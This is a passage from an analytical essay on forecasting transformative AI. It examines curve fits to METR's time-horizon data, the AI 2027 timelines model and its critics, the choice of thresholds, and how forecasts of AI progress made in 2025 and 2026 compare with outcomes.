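She also has to look at her decisions together. Suppose one bet on a coin of unknown bias loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and a second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Someone who considers every bias possible could refuse each bet because it might have a negative expected value, but taking both guarantees a gain of 5. The philosopher Adam Elga used this example to argue against imprecise probabilities, though some decision rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets. A government could make the same mistake by rejecting preparations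 for early AI because AI may come late, and rejecting long-term projects because it may come early.

For cases in the middle of the range, Sunstein considers "maximin", the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He finds it attractive when the worst case is terrible and avoiding it requires little sacrifice. Applied to AI without that condition, it could mean giving up enormous gains in health and wealth. Waiting for better information may help, but waiting has downsides that the policymaker cannot calculate either.

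She can at least publish the break-even probability, which here is 40%, and say why she acted as if the true chance were above or below it. This fits AI researcher Richard Ngo's advice in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023) to make claims people can discuss even if they disagree about how much uncertainty is unmeasurable. Someone who refuses to put a probability on transformative AI by 2036 can still check whether the programme costs 40 and whether it would prevent a loss of 100.

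## Whether the data can show the shape of the curve and where it must end

Many of the ranges that policymakers see come from forecasters who extended METR's trend until it reached some threshold. Each forecaster must choose a curve, which determines how quickly AI gets to longer tasks, and an endpoint, the task length at which AI could take over the research that improves it. Published error ranges often include only the uncertainty in the doubling time, given those two choices.

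### Four curves through the same points

Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, worked out how much the choice of curve affects the date. He used item response theory, which examiners use to compare students when some questions are harder than others. Each AI has an ability and each task a difficulty, and

log-odds of success = a × (ability − difficulty)

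where a is how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. Average difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Each task also gets a random amount of extra or reduced difficulty, because two tasks that both take a person an hour can be very different for an AI.

Moss then made ability depend on an AI's release date and tried four curves. If ability rises in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. On a quadratic curve, the doubling time keeps shrinking. A power law can bend either way, and it bent upwards when fitted to METR's data. A saturating curve is S-shaped and levels off. All four fitted the data about equally well, and they scored almost the same on a measure of how well they would predict data they had not been fitted to.

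The table gives Moss's average dates for two 50% time horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets. He chose 125 years because some forecasters use it as the point at which AI could replace a company's programmers.

| Ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
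| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss appears to define a month as all of its roughly 730 hours, whereas METR counts only 167 working hours. With METR's definition, both of the linear curve's dates would be about nine months earlier.

Suppose a forecaster cannot choose between the linear and quadratic curves and gives each half the weight. The variance of the combined date is

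½(σ₁² + σ₂²) + ((μ₁ − μ₂)/2)²

where μ is a curve's average date and σ its standard deviation. The first term is parameter uncertainty, and the second is structural uncertainty. For the 125-year horizon, the intervals imply standard deviations of about 7 and 11 months, and the average dates are 31 months apart. The two terms come to about 89 and 240, so roughly 70% of the variance comes from not knowing which curve is right. For the one-month horizon the share is nearer 60%, because the curves have had less time to separate.

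More precise estimates of each curve would therefore help very little. If both intervals were half as wide and the average dates stayed the same, the combined standard deviation would fall only from 18 months to 16. If a forecaster gives the saturating curve more than a 10% chance, the 80% interval for the 125-year horizon has no upper limit.

Moss points out that even these intervals are too narrow, because he treated the human task times as exactly known. He also tried a curve on which the time horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The data barely changed his initial guess about that date, so they contained almost no information about it.

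AI models released since then have not settled which curve is right. Moss's linear curve reaches a 12-hour horizon around July 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours in February, five months earlier, which favours the curves that accelerate. But the 95% interval for that estimate starts at 5.3 hours, almost exactly the linear curve's value for February, so the linear curve remains possible.

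### A bend instead of a curve

METR's Thomas Kwa told Moss that the data go back to 2019, and guessed that only the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole record. Moss added the older models and again found little difference between the four curves, but none of the curves fit a visible bend in mid-2024 well. METR (2026) had also noticed that the full record looked slightly less straight after it revised its tasks.

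A single bend in the trend and a smooth acceleration can produce very similar numbers. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These figures could reflect a doubling time that keeps shrinking, or a single switch from a slow exponential to a faster one, with 2024 as the transition.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, favours the view that growth switched to a faster rate in 2024, from about threefold a year to about tenfold. It predicts that growth will slow back down in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of AI companies' computing budgets. This is plausible because a company that uses 2% of its computing power for a technique can increase that share tenfold, but a company that already uses 40% cannot.

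The slowdown had not begun by November 2026. Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. If that rate continues from a horizon of one working week, AI reaches 125 work-years in about August 2030. If the doubling time returns to seven months in June 2027, it gets there in September 2033. None of Moss's four curves allows for such a change, and no fit to data from before a slowdown could show when it will start.

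### The sigmoid with a three-hour ceiling

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that growth might already be levelling off. They fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025:

h = K / (1 + e^(−r(d − d₀)))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. The inflection point, d₀, is the date when the curve stops getting steeper. METR had also tried a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues found one on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

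At the inflection point the exponent is zero, so h is exactly half of the ceiling, K. According to tdko, a forum commenter who compared METR's scores, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes and xAI's Grok 4 had a horizon of 110 minutes. Those models came out in April and July 2025, and interpolating between them gives a best horizon of about 103 minutes in early June. Doubling that puts the ceiling at around three hours and 25 minutes.

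METR had already published an estimate above the sigmoid's ceiling. In December 2025 it put Claude Opus 4.5 at four hours and 49 minutes, but the 95% interval started at one hour and 49 minutes, so that model alone could not rule out the ceiling. A fair comparison with later models must also allow for METR's new tasks, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same factor gives about five hours and 20 minutes, almost exactly where the interval that Cotra quotes for Opus 4.6 starts. Claude Mythos Preview's interval starts at eight and a half hours, and GPT-6 Astra's reported working week is more than seven times the adjusted ceiling, so growth did not level off where this sigmoid implied.

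The way Ge and colleagues fitted the curve helps explain why its ceiling was so low. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for an old model and a new one. Ge and colleagues instead minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by only 10% adds more than twice as much to the total error as predicting double GPT-4's 8.5 minutes. A handful of models from 2025 therefore determined most of the curve. Over a few months, almost any growth looks like a straight line, as does the middle of a sigmoid.

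The sigmoid had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The lower error is weak evidence for the sigmoid, because METR had not tried to minimise that error and the sigmoid has an extra parameter to adjust. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. The failure of their predicted ceiling doesn't undermine their argument about fragility, because their sigmoid is another curve that fitted past data closely but went wrong within months.

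Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which the time horizon is the product of two sigmoids, one for the basic language model and one for training it to reason step by step. The fitted curves have inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. They proved that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows roughly exponentially at first, slows as each technology matures, and levels off after the last one. On this view, a steady trend depends on a supply of new breakthroughs, and a forecaster has to judge whether another one as large as reasoning is coming, which can't be determined from METR's chart.

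METR rejects logistic curves (another name for sigmoids) because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. The algebra supports the second reason. Long before the inflection point, a sigmoid is almost identical to an exponential, E. At any later point,

h / E = 1 − h / K

so the shortfall from the exponential equals the fraction of the ceiling that AI has reached. If the horizon is 16 hours and the ceiling is 160, the sigmoid is only 10% below the exponential. Even at half the ceiling, AI is just one doubling behind, and METR's error range for a single model is wider than that. A run of several models would reveal the slowdown sooner, because the doubling time at the inflection point is twice what it was at the start.

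METR has found no evidence of a slowdown, which rules out a ceiling close to today's time horizon but is little evidence for or against a ceiling ten or a hundred times higher.

Forecasters sometimes choose the ceiling themselves instead of fitting it to the data. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* used RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and assumed that scores would level off at 2.0. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the physicist and blogger titotal used an algorithm to fit the ceiling and got a value close to the scores AI had already reached. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the timelines model, replied that this made no sense, because the fitted ceiling was about 0.5 and METR's own reference solutions scored 1.0. He was right to reject that ceiling, but his evidence came from outside the data used to fit the curve. The reference solutions also don't show that AI can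 reach 2.0.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic used the same timelines model to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", which could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. They started in 2025 from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth and about the same to superexponential growth, which accelerates without limit because every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

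If the first doubling takes T₀, then n doublings take

T₀ + 0.9T₀ + 0.9²T₀ + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹T₀ = 10T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The part in brackets is less than one however many doublings there are, so the total stays below ten times the first doubling time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, AI passes every possible threshold within 45 months. The table compares these shrinking doubling times with a constant one, counting 2,000 working hours as a year.

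| Threshold | Doublings from 15 minutes | At a constant 4.5 months | With each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 work-years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 trillion work-years | 52.8 | 238 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, raising the threshold from ten years to a trillion years delays the forecast date by eight months. Titotal noted that the formula gives a complex number for 2030. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

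A curve that breaks down far in the future can still be useful over a shorter period, but titotal argued that neither data nor theory supported this one, and that the choice to make each doubling 10% shorter than the last was arbitrary. The original model allowed no uncertainty in that figure, even though it determines when the horizon becomes infinite. The horizon becomes infinite after 90 months if each doubling is 5% shorter, and after 30 months if each is 15% shorter. In his January note for METR, Kwa wrote that changing the equivalent setting in the AI Futures Project's newer model could move the date of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

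Data from the first year would barely have helped to choose between the two curves in the table. Both start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Twelve months later, the predicted horizon is 95 minutes with a constant doubling time and 115 minutes on the accelerating curve. Opus 4.6, released almost a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. That is a little closer to the constant curve, but the two predictions differ by far less than the usual measurement error. After two years the predictions are about 10 and 38 hours, which METR could tell apart if it had enough long tasks.

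titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to show how little the older data constrained forecasts. The curves were almost indistinguishable up to 2025, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six other curves, each with some argument behind it, put a ten-year horizon anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never. The steepest has since proved wrong, because no model had a ten-year horizon in mid-2026.

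Critics also tested the forecast using a graph that the *AI 2027* team had circulated, on which the line reached four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025, which was good evidence against that line. tdko called it strong evidence against the superexponential model, but titotal had found that the graph did not come from the model, and Lifland agreed that it was unrepresentative.

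The full simulation also sped up every curve, including the one labelled "exponential", to allow for AI helping with its own development. titotal ran this part backwards and found it implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI assistance had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

#### Whether longer tasks get easier to reach

Lifland and Jurkovic's main argument for acceleration was that a year-long project needs few skills that a week-long one doesn't, so going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. Each step is between five and six doublings of task length, and if every doubling is 10% easier than the last, the later step is a little under twice as easy. titotal suspected that the later step is harder. An amateur can often get through a week's work by following tutorials,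 but a year-long project usually needs someone with years of experience, and AI has far fewer examples of such projects to learn from.

The disagreement is about how human time translates into difficulty for AI, a relationship Nguyen and Fithian estimated from METR's results. If ability keeps rising at a steady rate and each doubling of task length adds 10% less difficulty than the one before, the time horizon follows the *AI 2027* curve exactly. If each doubling instead adds 10% more, the horizon's doubling time keeps growing. Nguyen and Fithian's estimate stops at tasks of about 30 hours, so it cannot settle the disagreement for tasks that take a year. It does show that the relationship can change, because difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from two to 30 minutes.

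Another argument is that the horizon must eventually become infinite, because an AI that is better than people at everything should be able to do any task they can, however long. Kwa thinks this is a good argument for superexponential growth at some point. But METR scores AI on whether it succeeds, not on whether it does better than a person would. People fail more often on longer tasks, and an AI that is better than any of them could too, which would keep its horizon finite. The *AI 2027* forecasters acknowledged this difficulty.

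After titotal's critique, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo paid a $500 bounty for the errors titotal had found and withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration. Lifland conceded that the choice of superexponential curve was "fairly arbitrary" but found titotal's alternative less plausible. He also said it was not feasible to test every part of such a model against data while including all the factors that matter. He said the model gave more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 even without built-in acceleration. His revised version let acceleration begin later, because he found the argument for it stronger for very long tasks. Going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seemed much easier to him than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks.

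Lifland is right that leaving out acceleration is also a choice, since drawing a straight line assumes there is none. This justifies giving some weight to accelerating curves, but it doesn't support any particular rate of acceleration, and most of the difference between 2028 and 2050 comes from that rate.

### How long a task is long enough

The endpoint matters even if everyone agrees on the curve. Suppose the time horizon grows exponentially from 16 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Moss estimates that it doubles every 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months.

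| Endpoint | Working hours | Doublings from 16 hours | Months at 4.3 per doubling | Months at 3.7 to 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 167 | 3.4 | 15 | 13 to 17 |
| 10 work-years | 20,000 | 10.3 | 44 | 38 to 52 |
| 125 work-years | 250,000 | 13.9 | 60 | 52 to 71 |

Uncertainty about the doubling time moves the last date by about 20 months, whereas choosing 125 years instead of one month as the endpoint moves it by 45. Even the 2.3-fold error in the starting point that ErnestScribbler considered possible would move it by only about five months at this rate.

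The shape of the curve also affects how much the choice of endpoint matters. Getting from Moss's one-month horizon to his 125-year horizon takes 46 months on the linear curve but 25 on the quadratic one. A forecaster who expects acceleration can therefore worry less about the endpoint, but has to know how strong the acceleration will be.

One way to justify a threshold is by how long people take to do the projects that AI would take over. If a typical piece of AI research takes a person a few months, the threshold might be a horizon of a few months. However, METR's tasks are self-contained, and Kwa points out that most work lasting months requires collaboration. He asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or could do the whole project without feedback. He thought this question had no right answer because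 METR had no tasks in which the AI and a person take turns.

A forecaster might instead raise the threshold to allow for the gap between METR's tasks and real work. Lifland chose ten years for this reason, and Jurkovic chose a month and a half. If the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps that Naam found at OpenAI and Google held for much longer tasks, a 125-year horizon on METR's scale would equal three or four years of real work, which makes 125 years seem a less absurd requirement for replacing a company's programmers. If the gaps are growing, as Naam argues, even 125 years might not be enough.

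The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. A company might tolerate failure half the time on work that it can check cheaply, but not on work that it can't. Moss calculated that the best models of late 2025 could succeed 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task only if it was no longer than about six minutes, because some tasks are much harder for AI than others of the same length. On the linear curve, this stricter standard delays the 125-year horizon from July 2032 to August 2034. A statistician who works with METR made a similar calculation and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's published ones. He suspected that Moss's were so short because Moss had included tasks that nobody had timed, so errors in their estimated lengths looked like differences in difficulty.

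Nobody can time a person on a 125-year task. Large software projects take more than a century of labour, but teams divide up that work and correct one another. METR counts only tasks that people cannot easily split into independent parts. A 125-year horizon is therefore partly hypothetical. It extends the scale to tasks more than 8,000 times longer than about 30 hours, where the data in Nguyen and Fithian's study end.

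A longer horizon also doesn't guarantee the other abilities that research needs. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work that is hard to train AI to do because success is slow to confirm. If AI improves much more slowly at such choices than at programming, it could pass any threshold on METR's chart and still need people to decide what to work on.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project largely accepted the problem. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time of the update and 20 for an Automated Coder, with the amount above 1 doubling every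 five months. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

This endpoint is easier to defend, because uplift measures the effect on the engineers themselves. The group's full model requires an uplift of 32 instead of 20, which delays the date by only three and a half months. The larger uncertainty is in the present uplift. If it is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, an Automated Coder is 13 months away. If it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest possible value, an Automated Coder is 45 months away. Researchers can at least narrow that range by measuring the uplift of today's programmers.

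Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead found that time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue all gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which they took as somewhat encouraging. Each then published an overall forecast, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their 80% intervals all begin between January and June 2027, but Kokotajlo's ends in April 2030, Halstead's in January 2050 and Lifland's in October 2070.

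## How past AI forecasts and their error ranges have fared

It is too early to check the intervals that Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland gave for an Automated Coder, since all three begin in 2027. But many forecasts of test scores, revenue and scientific results for 2025 and 2026 can now be checked.

Forecasts can be consistently too high or too low, or their ranges can be too narrow or too wide, and one fault does not imply the other. Suppose a forecaster predicts a score of 50% every year, with an 80% interval from 30% to 70%, and the result is always 65%. Her predictions are consistently too low, but her range contains the result each time. Another forecaster might be right on average and still have most results fall outside his ranges because they are too narrow.

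### Recent forecasts were mostly too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by different groups, using his own article from March 2025 and forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he joined in August 2025. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took between six and 18.

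| Forecast | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| 80% time horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026 | Todd | On track in October |
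| AI assisting with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
| $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| $225 billion for all the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 | Todd | Possibly too high |

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel. He expected AI to reach 97% in 2030, so the actual score was more than three years ahead of his forecast.

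He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a test can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Avoiding the second mistake would not have been enough to predict 94%. FrontierMath scores rose from 24% in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model, to about 41% a year later. Repeating that gain in log-odds gives 60% for the end of 2026. Starting from 2%, the best score just before o3, the same method gives 96%. The forecast depends almost entirely on whether o3 was a lucky jump or part of the trend, and nobody could have known which from the scores alone.

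Forecasters who follow AI closely did well when tested over a single year. Epoch AI reported on 421 people who predicted results for the end of 2025. The organisers recruited them mainly through posts on X and a monthly newsletter, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
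| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

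The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect largely because of when people answered. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, people who answered before o3 gave a median forecast that AI had already passed by the end of 2024, a year early. Those who answered later started from a much higher score.

The revenue row is the most surprising because this group was more bullish about AI than almost anyone, yet it underestimated revenue by nearly half. The starting figure was a few months old, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold.

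An older set of forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament whose extinction estimates Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, 169 people answered 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they were not simply sceptical about all technology.

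The largest errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who predicted it. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

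*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a less pessimistic forecast. Its experts gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the chance is the same each year, that is about 6% a year over 15 years, so the experts considered such a result in 2026 unlikely but possible.

At least one forecaster underestimated how soon AI would compete with human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recounts a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver said AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems had probably caught up on the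 institute's own test by July 2026.

### Forecasts that came too early

Famous predictions about AI have a worse reputation, with some reason. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of "the loudest public predictions", and by September it had settled five. Only one came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were too early:

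- Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

A site that collects attention-grabbing predictions will include many that are too bold, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The kind of prediction is more informative. The successful one was about a competition with a mark scheme, and the failures were about jobs, everyday programming and intelligence in general. The other results follow a similar pattern, with revenue as the main exception. Forecasters underestimated test scores, but Todd and most of the panel were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Epoch AI's group expected the public to worry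 about technology far more than it did.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was also slightly early. It described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, and events have moved at 70–90% of the speed in the scenario. At 80%, an event due two years after publication takes two and a half. Todd considers this one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario also followed its writers' most likely year rather than their medians, which were later, so they should have expected a small delay. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

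### How far the survey medians moved

Surveys of AI researchers go back further, but their main questions have not resolved. What can be checked is whether the answers stay put.

| Survey | Even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the first date moved one year earlier and the second moved 28 years later, although the two events are nearly the same. Over the next 15 months or so, which included the launch of ChatGPT, the dates moved 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had reported a median between 2040 and 2050 from a survey in 2012 and 2013. The 2023 median falls inside that range, so the typical answer changed little over a decade of rapid progress,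 though the surveys used different questions and different people.

Some of this movement may come from the analysis. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and an analyst has to fit a curve to each respondent's answers and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgement.

Predictions for narrower tasks also moved both ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compared predictions for 18 tasks that researchers had also dated in 2016, and the dates given in 2022 and 2023 were later for 15 of them. This may not mean the 2016 dates were too early, because the survey kept tasks that AI could arguably already do, and anyone who still places such a task in the future will give a later year in each survey. From 2022 to 2023, the predicted dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved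 earlier, and the average change was one year.

Metaculus users revised their forecasts even more than the researchers did. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), their median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

The 2022 survey gave a 10% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2060, so the new median of 2047 was well inside the old range. The size of the revision therefore does not prove that the old range was too narrow. The revisions do show that a survey's median is a poor guide to the median two years later. The title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, on the December 2024 round, includes the phrase "sooner than we thought".

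### Whether the ranges were too narrow

The clearest evidence of overconfidence comes from forecasts that nobody has scored yet. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He did so because, as he wrote in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), many people have very confident opinions about AI and would have been equally confident five years earlier. He usually asked for a 90% interval rather than a single number.

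For one question in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update* (Carlini, 2025), readers gave 90% confidence intervals for the percentage of other participants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. They could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving an interval of 0 to 100. But their intervals disagreed so much that no result could fall inside more than half of them. Whatever happens in 2027, at least half the intervals will therefore miss, while only about 10% would miss if the readers' confidence were justified.

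Carlini saw the same overconfidence across his questions, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought AI was a fad. Some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Another reader gave a range from $2 billion to $20 trillion, which Carlini preferred. When asked how well AI would do in programming contests, a few gave ranges that ended below the top half of contestants, a level AI had probably already reached when they answered.

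If errors follow a bell curve around each reader's best guess, a range that contains the truth half the time must be made about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. That factor is a minimum, because the readers' ranges contained the truth half the time at best. However, the readers were volunteers with nothing at stake, and many had probably never been scored on an interval before.

Professional forecasters' ranges look better. By Todd's count, three of his five panel forecasts had outcomes within his intervals, and the other two forecasts were much too low. If misses were independent, even perfectly calibrated 80% intervals would miss at least two out of five outcomes about 26% of the time, and 90% intervals would do so 8% of the time. Todd's two misses were on tests of mathematics and programming, where scores tend to improve together, so a double miss is less surprising than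 these percentages suggest.

Cotra made a forecast in January 2026 that she thought was too low within two months. Her median for the year-end time horizon was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that METR's collection had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. With ten months of progress still to come, she no longer found it plausible that AI would fail half the time on 24-hour tasks. Her new guess was more than 100 hours.

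Cotra's January range has held up better than she expected. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about 40 hours is right at her 80th percentile. Outcomes should exceed a good forecaster's 80th percentile one time in five, so this result is consistent with a good forecast. Her January forecast was too low, but on present evidence she overcorrected, since 40 hours is well short of 100. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since January and the year is not over.

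Cotra's range was still narrow for such a noisy measure. If the errors behind METR's interval for Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours) follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle 60% of them span a factor of about three. Her 60% range spanned a factor of 2.7, so error in measuring a single model could account for all of it, without any uncertainty about how fast AI would improve.

### What to carry over to transformative AI

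People usually conclude from these results that forecasters should expect transformative AI sooner. The groups that underestimated the pace of progress include the 2022 tournament's participants, the researchers surveyed in 2024 and most of the 2025 panel. A forecaster who expects to keep moving her date earlier should move it now, because her current date does not reflect what she believes. The AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made another large move in November.

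But these errors have largely the same cause. AI improved faster after 2024, and that one change raised scores in mathematics, programming and computer use together. When n errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.6 independent ones. Twenty people who missed the same acceleration have therefore given us hardly more evidence of a lasting bias than one or two would.

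A forecaster who extrapolates from the recent trend has already taken the surprise into account, so moving the date again would count it twice. Todd says he had corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Psychological explanations don't settle the direction either. A commenter in Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* used to think people forecast AGI too early because they hoped to live to see it, but now thinks the bias ran the other way.

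Forecasts of test scores and revenue can be checked within months, and forecasters mostly expected test scores to rise more slowly than they did. But Ord defines transformative AI by its effects on the world, and forecasts about jobs and the economy have been about right or too early. Moving a forecast earlier is therefore easiest to justify if it relies on survey medians or growth rates from before 2024 and the event depends mainly on technical ability. An earlier date is hard to justify if the forecast already uses METR's recent doubling time to date a change in the whole economy.

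The case for wider ranges depends less on the recent acceleration. Carlini's readers were overconfident regardless of how AI develops, and people who forecast transformative AI get no regular feedback to learn from. But many published ranges are already very wide. Ord's runs from three years to 100, and nothing in these results suggests that it should be wider. Widening makes most sense for ranges that come from a single fitted trend or a single expert.

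Across all the questions put to Murphy and colleagues' panel, about half of the total variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Someone who trusts the experts equally should include both halves. This suggests a range about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's, because the variance doubles.

For dates, it is natural to apply this to the ratio between the ends of the range, because arrival times are skewed. For example, an expert's 80% interval might run from two to ten years from now.

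| Correction | 80% interval |
|---|---|
| None | 2 to 10 years |
| 1.4 times as wide | 1.4 to 14 years |
| Every date a quarter closer | 1.5 to 7.5 years |
| Both | 1.1 to 10.5 years |

The two corrections add up at the near end of the range but nearly cancel at the far end. An expert who accepts both should prepare for arrival in little more than a year, but has no reason to stop planning for a ten-year wait.

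## How recursive self-improvement changes the growth equation

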